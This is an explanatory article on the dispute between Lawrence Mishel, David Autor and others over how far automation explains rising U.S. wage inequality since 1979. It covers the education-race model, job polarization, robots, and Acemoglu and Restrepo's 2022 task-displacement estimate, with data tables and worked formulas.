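# Lawrence Mishel, David Autor and the dispute over automation and U.S. wage inequality

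## The wage trends in dispute and the education explanation

Hourly wages in the United States have grown much more unequal since the late 1970s. High earners pulled away from the middle of the wage scale, and a small group at the very top pulled away from everyone else. Economists mostly agree on these trends, but they disagree about how much of the change came from automation, meaning machines or software taking over tasks that workers used to do, and how much came from employers gaining the power to pay less.

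Lawrence Mishel is an economist at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington research group that campaigns for higher minimum wages and stronger unions. Since the 1990s he has argued that automation explains little of the rise in inequality. In *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, Mishel (2022) calls this explanation weak for the whole period after 1979 and finds no basis for it from the mid-1990s on. He blames employer power, the ability of employers to hold pay below what it would be if workers had more bargaining power.

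David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, has done much of the research on how computers change the demand for different kinds of labor. In a 2020 interview he listed four forces behind inequality, including a slowdown in college completion in the early 1980s and the computerization of work that follows well-understood rules. Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo have developed a theory in which machines take tasks away from particular groups of workers, and in 2022 they published an estimate of how much this affected wages.

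### Wage gaps since 1979

A percentile gap is a ratio between the wages at two points of the distribution. In 2025, according to EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, a worker at the 10th percentile (a tenth of workers earn less) made $14.56 an hour, the median worker $25.67 and a worker at the 90th percentile $64.52. Dividing $64.52 by $25.67 gives a 90/50 gap of 2.51. Dividing $25.67 by $14.56 gives a 50/10 gap of 1.76. Since EPI also publishes the growth of each wage after inflation, one can work the same ratios backwards:

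| Year | 90/50 gap | 50/10 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| 1987 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 2000 | 2.25 | 1.96 |
| 2019 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 2025 | 2.51 | 1.76 |

The 50/10 gap widened fast until 1987, because real pay at the 10th percentile fell by 16 percent while the median hardly moved. It then drifted down, and after unusually large raises for low-wage workers during and after the pandemic, it is about where it was in 1979. The 90/50 gap kept growing for forty years and levelled off only after 2019.

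The spread is larger higher up the wage scale. In a 2021 report for EPI, Mishel and his colleague Josh Bivens put the 95/50 gap at 2.20 for both men and women in 1979. By 2019 it was 4.12 among men and 3.12 among women. Household surveys cannot measure pay at the very top, so Mishel and Bivens use Social Security records of annual wages for that group. Between 1979 and 2019, real annual wages grew by 26 percent for the bottom 90 percent of earners, 160 percent for the top 1 percent and 345 percent for the top 0.1 percent. The top 1 percent's share of all wages rose from 7.3 to 13.2 percent.

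The rise in within-group wage inequality has also been a problem for nearly every theory. Between-group inequality means wage differences between groups defined by traits such as education, age and sex, such as the gap between the average college graduate and the average high-school graduate. Within-group inequality means differences among people in the same group, such as the gap between a social worker and a fund manager who are both college graduates of the same age and sex. Roughly 60 percent of the increase in wage inequality occurred within education groups, according to EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, the fullest statement of Mishel's case. On that figure, even a complete explanation of why college graduates earn more than other workers would leave more than half of the increase unexplained.

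### The race between education and technology

Economists first looked to education to explain wage inequality. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* summarizes Autor's history of the subject, which covers four frameworks, starting with the "education race". This framework is based on skill-biased technological change, which is technology that raises employers' demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. It is meant to explain the college premium, the percentage by which college graduates' hourly wages exceed those of comparable high-school graduates. In EPI's series, the premium rose from 21.6 percent in 1979 to 44.5 percent in 2000 for men, and from 29.2 to 48.7 percent for women.

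Jan Tinbergen introduced the underlying model in 1974. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy turned it into something one could estimate in 1992, Claudia Goldin and Katz made it famous in their 2008 book *The Race Between Education and Technology*, and Autor, Goldin and Katz updated it in 2020. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, gives the current version. The economy employs skilled workers $L_S$ (roughly, graduates) and unskilled workers $L_U$, who are imperfect substitutes for each other, and produces output

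$Q = [\alpha (a L_S)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)(b L_U)^{\rho}]^{1/\rho}$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how productive technology makes each group, and $\alpha$ is the share of work activities that goes to skilled labor. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other. Skill-biased technological change is a rise in $\alpha$ or in $a/b$.

Now assume competitive labor markets, so that employers pay each group what its last hour of work adds to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logarithms gives

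$\ln(w_S/w_U) = \frac{1}{\sigma}[D - \ln(L_S/L_U)]$

where $D$ bundles together all the technology terms and goes by the name of relative demand. This is the race. If demand for graduates grows faster than their supply, the premium rises. If supply grows faster, it falls.

Researchers can't observe $D$ directly, so they infer its growth from wages and the number of graduates. Rearranging the equation shows that growth in demand equals $\sigma$ times the growth in the log premium, plus the growth in relative supply. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.7, and that over a decade the premium rises by 10 log points while relative supply rises by 30. (A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the logarithmic scale, or about one percent for small changes.) Demand must then have grown by 17 plus 30, or 47 log points. If the premium had stayed flat with the same growth in supply, demand would have grown by only 30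 log points, and one would conclude that technological change had favored graduates less. The calculation uses no measurements of computers, robots or software. Katz and Murphy's version, fitted to data from 1963 to 1987, explains the premium by relative supply and a straight-line time trend, and only the trend represents technology.

One reason to call $D$ technology, which Katz points out in the slides for his 2025 talk, is that industries, and even individual plants, hired a growing proportion of educated workers while those workers were getting relatively more expensive. A shift of spending toward industries that employ graduates would not easily explain this. Katz also cites studies that link computers, research spending and new equipment to a more skilled workforce. This is decent evidence that technology was part of $D$, but it does not show that technology was all of it.

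The evidence on supply is stronger, because years of schooling can be counted. Americans born in 1876 averaged 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 averaged 13.2, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. Between the 1951 and 1993 birth cohorts, the gain fell to 0.27 years per decade. Comparing the years after 1980 with 1939–1979, Katz attributes three quarters of the change in the race to this slowdown in supply and one quarter to faster growth in demand. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of the talk, the governor of the Bank of Canada asked about other countries. Katz replied that Canada had seen similar shifts in demand but had kept expanding its supply of graduates and had not had the same growth in inequality.

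### Mishel's objections

Mishel's basic objection is about timing. Automation has been going on for two hundred years, including the 1950s and 1960s, when the median worker's real pay rose without any growth in inequality. For automation to explain the growth in inequality after 1979, it must have outpaced schooling in a way it had not before. Showing that machines replaced workers, even a great many, is not enough.

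This argument is logically sound, and the race model already includes it. But technology can also pull ahead without speeding up if schooling slows down, and according to Katz's split, this is mostly what happened after 1980. Anyone who accepts the split can answer Mishel for the 1980s and 1990s, but their explanation gives schooling a larger role than computers, which is quite different from the popular story about automation.

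After 2000 the objection bites much harder. EPI's figures for average annual growth, in log points, are these:

| Period | 95/50 gap | College premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–2000 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2000–2019 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Over the nineteen years to 2019, the upper wage gap grew by about 19 log points and the premium by between 2 and 3. Because the premium had nearly stopped growing, it is a poor candidate for explaining why high earners pulled away from the median.

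The claim that growth in the upper gap sped up is the weaker half of the comparison. In EPI's figures by sex, the women's 95/50 gap grew more slowly after 2000 than before (about 0.7 log points a year, compared with 1.0), and the men's gap jumps from 3.59 to 4.36 between 2017 and 2018, which looks more like a measurement quirk than a change in pay. The 90/50 gap in the first table above grew at nearly the same rate in both periods. Mishel's point does not depend much on the acceleration, though, because steady growth in the gap alongside a stalled premium supports it nearly as well.

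A more serious objection is that Mishel's premium compares high-school graduates with people who stopped at a four-year degree, which excludes everyone with an advanced degree. Katz said in the Jackson Hole discussion that the main increase this century has been in the return to post-college training, while a large influx of graduates from less selective colleges has pushed down wages at the bottom of the college group. Lawyers, doctors and MBAs are well represented near the 95th percentile, so some of the inequality that looks unrelated to schooling in Mishel's comparison is probably a return to more schooling.

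Mishel then uses the model's own estimates to argue against it. The relative supply of graduates grew slowly between 1999 and 2017, which should have raised the premium, but the premium barely moved. In the model, only slower growth in relative demand can account for this. Using estimates that Autor, Goldin and Katz published in 2020, he calculates that relative demand for graduates grew 45.8 percent more slowly in 1999–2017 than in 1979–1999, and 41.8 percent more slowly than in 1959–1999. The three economists called the slowdown "puzzling". If demand for graduates is a proxy for automation, then automation had less effect on wages in the years when people worried about it most.

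Mishel elsewhere rejects that "if." He argues that the premium moves for many reasons, including unions, minimum wages and trade, so one cannot deduce the effect of automation from wages and supply. If so, the 45.8 percent does not measure automation either. The figure is best read as an argument on his opponents' terms, since those who trust the model must accept the slowdown. The slowdown may also be partly an artifact of leaving out the minimum wage. Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, added the real minimum wage to the standard equation and found a much smaller slowdown in skill-biased change, or none at all. The journal version, Vogel (2025), makes a more modest claim, that minimum wages "play a role" in the path of the premium.

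Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, built a measure of technology that does not come from wage data. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and job postings. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) puts the number of new technologies at 25 to 30 a year before 1970, close to 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In the researchers' model, college graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers do, so a burst of new technologies raises the college premium until those technologies become standard. The model yields a 32 percent rise in the premium between 1980 and 2010 and a flattening afterwards.

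In the decades when the premium was rising, this count of new technologies shows the acceleration Mishel asked for, and it also supports him on the period since. But the count includes more than automation, since many of the technologies will have created work for graduates without replacing tasks that anyone else did.

Mishel also raises simpler objections. Graduates' own real wages did not rise between 2000 and 2014, which is odd if employers were desperate for them. The model does not account for the top 1 percent. It also cannot explain the bottom half of the distribution, where the 50/10 gap stopped growing even though middle-wage workers have more schooling than low-wage ones. *What Does Human Capital Do?* (Acemoglu and Autor 2012) also identified this last failing, which helped move the field toward theories of job polarization.

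### Katz's reply and the record since 2015

Katz's August 2025 talk at the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole is the closest thing to a recent reply from the model's supporters. He defends the model as a long-run account. He says the race, with steadily growing demand for skill and an uneven supply of it, explains "for the most part" how American wages evolved from the 19th century to around 2015. The premium fell when high schools spread after 1910, dipped when large numbers of graduates entered the labor market in the 1970s, and rose when supply growth slowed after 1980.

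Katz attributes 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to rising returns to education, but only 33 percent of the growth between 2000 and 2023. For the whole period since 1980, he puts the share at 54 percent in his slides and names rising inequality among the college-educated, including the top 1 percent, as the other major component. His 54 percent is higher than the 40 percent or so that Mishel's figure leaves for differences between education groups, though the two calculations cover different years. Katz's lower estimate for the years since 2000 brings him close to Mishel on that period, and he too finds that growth in demand for graduates sped up in the 1980s and slowed afterwards.

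Since 2015 the model has made a new kind of error. The college wage premium has been flat, but the updated 2008 equation predicts a higher premium for the 2020s than graduates receive, and the gap is largest after the pandemic. Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons, each with a question mark. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, let the model's parameters vary over time and split workers by age and sex, and still attribute the stagnation mainly to slower skill-biased technological change.

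José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), find that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 on their measure. Under the usual supply-and-demand accounting, that implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that goes back to 1914. Wage growth slowed most in occupations with high exposure to generative AI, where graduates are over-represented, and they calculate that this pattern accounts for about 28 percent of the drop in the premium. If they are right, automation can narrow the college premium as well as widen it, and a flat premium is weaker evidence of slow automation than Mishel takes it to be. However, they describe the pattern as noncausal, and the blogger who posted the abstract does not think AI caused it.

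## Job polarization and the pace of automation

The race model had only two kinds of workers, so it could not explain the bottom half of the wage distribution. Economists who still saw computers as a main cause of inequality needed a theory in which technology hurts workers in the middle of the wage scale more than those at the bottom. They found one by looking at the tasks people do at work instead of the degrees they hold.

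### The theory of routine tasks

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor builds on his 2003 work with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. He explains that before a computer can do a task, a programmer must understand every step and write the steps down. This is possible for routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. It is much harder for tasks people can do but cannot fully explain, such as developing a hypothesis or organizing a closet. Autor also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the decline after 1980.

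In 2006 Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney used this idea to explain job polarization, in which high-wage and low-wage occupations gain employment share while middle-wage ones lose it. Autor brought the theory to policymakers in a 2010 report, and in 2011 Acemoglu and Autor gave it a formal model with three skill levels. The argument has four premises:

1. Computers replace workers in routine tasks.
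2. Routine work sits mainly in middle-wage occupations, such as clerical and production jobs.
3. Those occupations shrink, while employment grows in high-wage jobs that need judgment (managers, lawyers, doctors) and in low-wage jobs that are hard to program (cleaners, cooks).
4. Pay in the middle therefore falls relative to pay at both ends, and the wage distribution polarizes too.

If all four were true, computers would explain why the 90/50 gap kept growing after the 50/10 gap had stopped.

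### Employment in the middle

Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt tested the argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don’t Blame the Robots* (2013), using data and programs that Autor gave them. They largely accept the premises about routine work. They think technology is the main reason white-collar jobs have replaced clerical and factory jobs, and that trade contributed. But they dispute both that employment patterns changed when wage patterns did and that one caused the other.

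Earlier researchers had relied mostly on the census, which is taken once a decade. Mishel and his co-authors used the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey with better data on hourly pay. They ranked occupations by their average wage in 1979, sorted them into percentiles, and measured how each percentile's share of employment changed in 1979–1989, 1989–2000 and 2000–2007. New occupation codes in 1983 and 2003 made some occupations seem to grow or shrink suddenly, so the three economists replaced the change in each of those years with the average change in the surrounding years.

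Middle-wage occupations were already losing employment share in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality was not growing, and after 1979 they lost about 4.5 percentage points a decade. High-wage occupations grew from 20.9 percent of employment in 1959 to 25.2 percent in 1979 and 34.0 percent in 2007, in figures that Mishel and colleagues take from Acemoglu and Autor. The share of low-wage service jobs also changed smoothly. The 50/10 wage gap, however, rose sharply and then stopped growing, and steady trends in employment do not explain this sudden change well.

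Acemoglu and Autor had found such a break in the census data, where employment growth rose steadily from low-wage to high-wage occupations in the 1980s but followed a U shape in the 1990s. In the adjusted survey data, though, employment growth was weaker in the middle than at the bottom in both decades. If that is right, the same employment pattern accompanied collapsing pay at the bottom in the 1980s and recovering pay there in the 1990s. But this finding depends heavily on how one handles the 1983 change in occupation codes. The curves also fit loosely. An occupation's initial wage accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in employment growth in the 1980s, 17 percent in the 1990s and 4 percent in 2000–2007. A loose curve can still describe a real trend, but the poor fit is a reason to be wary of arguments that depend on small differences in shape between decades.

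The finding for the years after 1999 is much firmer, because Autor's own charts show it. At the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2014, Autor wrote that the U-shape "came increasingly to resemble a downward ramp in the 2000s." Low-wage occupations were growing, while the top fifth of occupations had no relative growth between 1999 and 2007 and only a modest recovery by 2012. Autor had been the discussant for the EPI paper at the American Economic Association meeting in January 2013, according to *David Autor Discovers the Rebirth of Middle Skill Jobs* (2014) from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), which published the paper jointly with EPI.

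Mishel welcomed this in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*. He was right that it was a large concession, but it was narrower than his post suggests. Mishel attributes to Autor the findings that occupational employment trends "do not drive wage patterns" and that technological explanations "have failed", but both statements are headings from the 2013 EPI paper. Autor still held that computerization had contributed strongly to employment polarization. He conceded that the pattern had faded after 1999 and that it need not carry over to wages.

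Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, find that the share of employment in low-wage occupations trended upward only from 2002 to 2012, and that the growth others had found before 2002 comes from a change in occupation codes in the 2000 census. They also grouped individual workers by real hourly wage, using fixed thresholds, and found that since 1973 the middle groups have shrunk, the top group has grown a great deal and the bottom group has shrunk slightly. Women have moved up the wage scale since 1982, while men moved down it in the 1980s. Hunt and Nunn conclude that computers cannot have caused both occupational polarization and rising inequality, because computerization and the rise in inequality were both under way long before 2002.

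That conclusion is a little too strong. Hunt and Nunn read the theory as requiring low-wage occupations to gain employment share, while other economists require only that they do better than middle-wage ones. Among workers without a college education, the share in low-wage occupations has been rising. Hunt and Nunn acknowledge that rising education levels could be hiding polarization in the workforce as a whole, and that this is difficult to test. Even so, the pattern that the theory's supporters are left defending is much less visible than the U-shaped chart that made the theory famous.

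### From jobs to wages

The premise about wages matters most for inequality, and until 2013 the evidence for it was mainly that jobs and wages had both polarized in the 1990s. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt tested the link between the two directly. If computers reduce the demand for clerks, clerks' pay should fall relative to other workers' as their jobs disappear. The table shows what share of the variation across occupations or wage levels, sorted into percentiles, each link in this chain explains.

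| Period | Changes in occupations' wages explained by changes in their employment | Changes in the overall wage distribution explained by changes in occupations' wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | 1% | 11.7% |
| 1989–2000 | Under 1% | Under 3% |
| 2000–2007 | Almost none | Under 3% |

The relationship between employment and wages was not statistically significant in any of the three periods, and in 2000–2007 it had the wrong sign. Employment and wages also did not move together in the service occupations. Nearly all of their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and their pay fell in the 2000s, when their share was rising.

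Inequality also grew mostly within occupations. Hunt and Nunn calculate that 86 percent of the increase in the variance of log wages between 1973 and 2018 was among people in the same detailed occupation. Mishel and his co-authors find that the mix of occupations did matter in some cases, accounting for 3.4 of the 8.0 log points by which the women's 90/50 gap grew in the 1990s and 4.4 of the 4.9 log points by which their 50/10 gap grew between 2000 and 2007. For men, it explains very little of the growth in the 90/50 gap in the 1980s and 1990s, and roughly a third of the slower growth between 2000 and 2007.

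Autor first replied that technical change could also cause inequality within occupations. Dean Baker of CEPR, who reports this reply in *Wage Inequality* (2013), agreed that it could, but pointed out that a theory about the demand for different occupations doesn't explain inequality within them. The two also argued about motives, which have no bearing on the data. Autor thought Mishel's circle disliked technological explanations because Congress can't do anything about technology, and Baker answered that rich and powerful people have reasons to like such explanations.

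Autor replied in 2014 that many displaced clerks and machine operators end up competing for cleaning and restaurant jobs, which most adults can learn quickly. He argued that this added supply of workers pushes down pay in those jobs even as employment grows, so employment polarization should produce wage polarization only when labor markets are tight. This is a sensible account of why low-wage jobs can multiply without paying more, but it gives up much of the theory's purpose, since economists had adopted it partly to explain why low wages caught up with middle wages in the 1990s. Mishel adds that crowding does not readily explain why pay in low-wage occupations kept pace with pay in middle-wage ones in the 1980s, did much better in the 1990s and much worse in the 2000s.

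A better defense of the theory is that average occupational wages can mislead when the workforce changes. Suppose three clerks earn $16, $20 and $24 an hour, an average of $20. Software takes over part of their work, all three wages fall by 5 percent, and the lowest-paid clerk leaves. The other two now earn $19.00 and $22.80, so the average rises to $20.90 even though employment has fallen by a third and every clerk took a pay cut. If the workers who leave shrinking occupations, or those who join growing ones, tend to be low-paid, average wages could hide a real link between demand and pay.

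Hunt and Nunn, who are critics of the polarization theory, point out that occupational averages are poor proxies for individual wages. In 1983 only three of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages. This weakens both the charts that supporters of polarization drew and the test that Mishel and his co-authors ran. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) describes how to avoid the problem by following groups of workers, defined by traits such as age, sex and education, according to the jobs those groups held in 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo take this approach in their later work. The clerk example shows only that a missing correlation could hide a real wage loss. It does not show how large the loss was or change the finding that the U-shape is absent after 1999.

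### Autor's view in 2022

Autor helped found the theory, and his 2022 review shows how far he has moved from it. He credits the education race with explaining the college premium over very long periods. But in the theory's usual form, technology makes at least some workers more productive and harms nobody directly, so it should not reduce anyone's real pay. Between 1979 and 2017, the real weekly earnings of full-time men with only a high-school diploma fell by 21 percent, and those of men without one fell by 25 percent, even though workers without a degree were becoming scarcer. Autor allows that weaker unions, lower real minimum wages and globalization may have contributed. In the task model, technology can also cause such losses, because machines can replace people.

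Autor says the model clearly predicts a U-shape in employment but, because of crowding, is "formally ambiguous" about a U-shape in wages. He therefore no longer treats wage polarization as a general consequence of job polarization, which is close to what Mishel argued in 2013. They still disagree about whether automation lowered the pay of particular groups of workers.

The review also conflicts with EPI's figure that roughly 60 percent of the growth in inequality occurred within education groups. Autor attributes about 60 percent of the growth between 1980 and 2017 to widening gaps between education groups, which gives education a considerably larger role than EPI's figure does. For 2000 to 2017, he attributes 40 percent to those gaps, leaving 60 percent within groups, which matches EPI's figure. Autor and EPI both cite a 2020 paper by Autor, Goldin and Katz.

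Autor then discusses a weakness of the task model, which is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks. New kinds of work keep appearing, and he and his colleagues estimate that more than 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore added new tasks to the model, so that automation removes some work from people while new tasks create some. In a 2019 paper, they estimated the two effects indirectly from changes in the labor share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. They estimated that the effects roughly balanced between 1950 and 1987 and that automation outpaced new tasks from 1987 to 2017.

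Mishel argues that automation can explain rising inequality only if it accelerated. In the newer model, however, workers can lose ground at a constant pace of automation if new tasks arrive more slowly or go to different people. Autor finds some evidence of the latter. Before 1980, most new work for people without a college education was in middle-wage fields such as construction, production and clerical work, and after 1980 it shifted toward low-paid personal services. But the 2019 estimate of both automation and the creation of new tasks is based on the labor share, so it is weak evidence against the view that employers' growing power reduced that share.

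### The dispute over robots

In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo published a study of industrial robots, which can be counted. They divided the United States into commuting zones, which are local labor markets, and compared zones where many people worked in robot-using industries with zones where few did. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse in the more exposed zones. Using a model of trade between zones, they estimated that robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs nationwide.

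Mishel and Bivens responded in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017). They accept the local estimates, which they call "high-quality", but not the national total. If a car factory in one state installs robots and cars become cheaper, drivers in other states have more money to spend in restaurants, and workers are needed to build the robots. A comparison between zones counts the jobs lost near the factory but misses many of the jobs gained elsewhere.

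Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model because they knew this, and they called their work only a first step. Mishel and Bivens object to the model's assumptions that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and that supply and demand alone set wages, with no role for unions or other institutions. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo found that unemployment rose in zones with many robots, which is hard to reconcile with full employment.

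They also argue that the effect is small even if one accepts the model. The upper estimate is about 40,000 jobs lost a year, and they calculate that Chinese imports reduced the employment rate four times as fast between 1999 and 2007. In the same study, other investment in information technology had neutral or positive effects on local employment, which suggests that robots are not representative of automation in general.

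Mishel and Bivens are persuasive about the national job count. But wage inequality depends on how workers fare relative to one another, and the local estimates they accept show that workers in places with many robots lost ground to workers elsewhere. The study does not show how much this added to the national wage gap between, say, the 90th percentile and the median.

### Has automation sped up?

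If automation were surging, Mishel and Bivens reason, one should see it in output per hour and in spending on equipment and software. They report these average annual growth rates, in percent:

| Period | Labor productivity | Capital | IT hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
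| 2002–2007 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 2007–2016 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

All four measures slowed after 2002. In the late 1990s, investment was rapid and broad wage growth was the best in a generation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that faster automation generally holds wages down.

The table supports Mishel less well for the earlier period. Mishel and Bivens say that indicators of automation fell between 1973 and 1995. Productivity growth did fall, but hardware investment grew faster than before and software investment rose sharply. These two measures are the most relevant to a theory about computers, and the period includes the 1980s, when the 50/10 gap widened most. Some of the investment growth started from a tiny base, so it does not prove that computers were already replacing many workers. But the figures can't rule out an acceleration in automation when inequality began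 to rise.

Mishel and Bivens also measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed. For 250 occupations, they added up the absolute changes in employment share over each decade and divided by two to avoid counting every move twice. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of employment and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, with nothing else changing, the result would be 2 percent. The actual figure was between 11.8 and 13.4 percent in each decade from 1940 to 1980, about 9 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and 6.3 percent in the 2000s. The decline of farming inflates the early numbers, but even without farm jobs, change in the 2000s was 45 percent slower than in 1940–1980.

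These measures are all indirect. Investment figures include spending on machines that help workers as well as machines that replace them, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation can displace many workers while raising productivity only a little. A secretary whose typing and filing a computer now does may still be counted as a secretary, so occupation counts miss some of the changes in tasks that the theory describes. The evidence against popular stories of an automation boom in the 2000s is strong, but it is much weaker against a slower process that harmed particular groups.

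More recent work supports Mishel on the pace of change. Deming, Ong and Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), measured changes in the structure of the U.S. labor market back to 1880 and found that 1990–2017 was less disruptive than any earlier period. They also report that the labor market is no longer polarizing. Employment has declined in low- and middle-paid occupations and grown in highly paid ones, and growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled.

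The same researchers find that change has been very rapid since the pandemic. The share of employment in science and technology jobs has grown by more than 50 percent since 2010, and retail sales employment fell by 25 percent in a decade, a drop they think is probably due to online shopping. So the slow pace that Mishel and Bivens documented through 2016 may not describe the 2020s. The newer figures don't restore support for the polarization theory, however, since low-wage workers got unusually large raises around the pandemic without a boom in low-wage jobs. Autor's point about tight labor markets fits those raises better than rising demand for service work does.

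## Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 estimate of task displacement

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) examine whether automation lowered the pay of particular groups of workers. For each of 500 demographic groups, they measure task displacement, the share of the group's tasks lost directly to automation, and compare it with the change in the group's wages between 1980 and 2016. They conclude that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure, the pattern of average wages across demographic groups.

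### How automation can lower a wage

Unlike the race model, the task model allows technology to lower a group's real wage. Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever group of workers or machine does it most cheaply. The wage of group $g$ is then

$w_g = \left(\frac{y}{\ell_g}\right)^{1/\lambda} A_g^{(\lambda-1)/\lambda}\, \Gamma_g^{1/\lambda}$

Here $y$ is total output, $\ell_g$ is the labor the group supplies, and $A_g$ is the group's general productivity. The task share $\Gamma_g$ is roughly the range of tasks that firms assign to the group. The elasticity $\lambda$ measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another.

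Automation shrinks $\Gamma_g$. If the group's labor supply and productivity stay the same, its wage changes by about

$\Delta \ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\Delta \ln y - \text{share of tasks lost})$

Cheaper production raises output, which helps every group. The loss of tasks hurts only the group that used to do them, and that group's real wage falls if the share of tasks it loses exceeds the growth in output. With $\lambda = 1$, a group that loses 20 percent of its tasks while output grows by 5 percent takes a real pay cut of about 15 percent.

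The formula also treats ordinary productivity gains differently than the race model does. When $\lambda = 1$, the exponent on $A_g$ is zero, so making a group better at the work it already does raises its wage only by raising total output. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the same improvement also pushes the group's wage down, because fewer hours of that work are needed.

### Measuring the tasks each group lost

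No survey records which tasks machines have taken over from which workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the losses from each industry's labor share. When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay someone for it goes to the machine's owner, and the labor share falls. They divide this loss among groups of workers by assuming that only routine tasks can be automated and that machines within an industry take over the same fraction of every group's routine tasks.

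Suppose that routine jobs account for half of all wages in car manufacturing, and that automation cuts the industry's labor share by 30 percent. Machines must have taken over 60 percent of the routine work. A group that earns 75 percent of its car-industry wages in routine jobs has therefore lost 45 percent of its tasks there. A shorter way to get the same answer is to multiply the 30 percent by 1.5, the group's routine share divided by the industry's. In the *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the general formula, which adds up these losses over all industries $i$:

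$\text{displacement}_g = \sum_i \omega_g^i \times \frac{\omega_{gi}^R}{\omega_i^R} \times \left(-\Delta \ln s_i^{L,\text{auto}}\right)$

The first term is the share of the group's earnings that comes from industry $i$. The second is the group's relative specialization in routine jobs in that industry, and the third is the proportional fall in the industry's labor share due to automation.

Say the group earns 40 percent of its wages in car manufacturing and 60 percent in restaurants, where it does an average amount of routine work and automation cut the labor share by 5 percent. Its displacement is

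$0.4 \times 1.5 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 1.0 \times 0.05 = 0.21$

or 21 percent of its tasks. One of the main regressions gives a coefficient of −1.36. Multiplying the two gives −0.286 on the logarithmic scale, which means a wage about 25 percent lower, relative to a group with no displacement. This says nothing about whether the real wage fell, because any gain that automation brought to all groups equally drops out of the comparison.

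Labor shares can fall for reasons other than automation. To isolate its effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted the change in labor share in each of 49 industries between 1987 and 2016 from the industry's adoption of robots, dedicated machinery and specialized software. These three proxies explain 45 percent of the variation across industries. The "automation-driven" version of the measure uses only the predicted part of the fall, and a second version uses the whole observed fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in the abstract of their 2021 working paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, that their variable also captures offshoring, to a lesser degree.

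The estimate improves on the race model, which includes no measurements of machines. But all the automation data come from 49 industries, so the 500 groups do not provide 500 independent observations. The industry data also start seven years after the wage data. The comparison therefore assumes that the industries that automated after 1987 were also the ones automating in the early 1980s, when the 50/10 gap widened fastest.

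### Displacement and wages from 1980 to 2016

The groups are combinations of sex, education, age, race and whether someone was born in the United States. Sorting workers into fifths by automation-driven displacement gives this picture:

| Fifth of workers | Tasks lost | Change in real hourly wage | Change in employment rate (points) | College graduates | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least displaced | 3.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 | 88% | 81% |
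| Second | 14.0% | +3.2% | −2.2 | 1% | 69% |
| Third | 19.2% | +5.7% | −0.8 | Under 1% | 38% |
| Fourth | 23.1% | −6.1% | −10.4 | Under 1% | 78% |
| Most displaced | 27.7% | −12.0% | −18.5 | Under 1% | Nearly 100% |

Nearly all the graduates are in the first row, so displacement and education overlap a great deal. The other four rows are more informative because they have so few graduates that the college premium can't explain the differences between them. Wage changes in those rows range from a gain of nearly 6 percent to a loss of 12 percent, and the groups that lost the most tasks had the largest wage losses. The third fifth did better than the second, probably because most of its members are women, whose wages grew faster than men's for other reasons as well.

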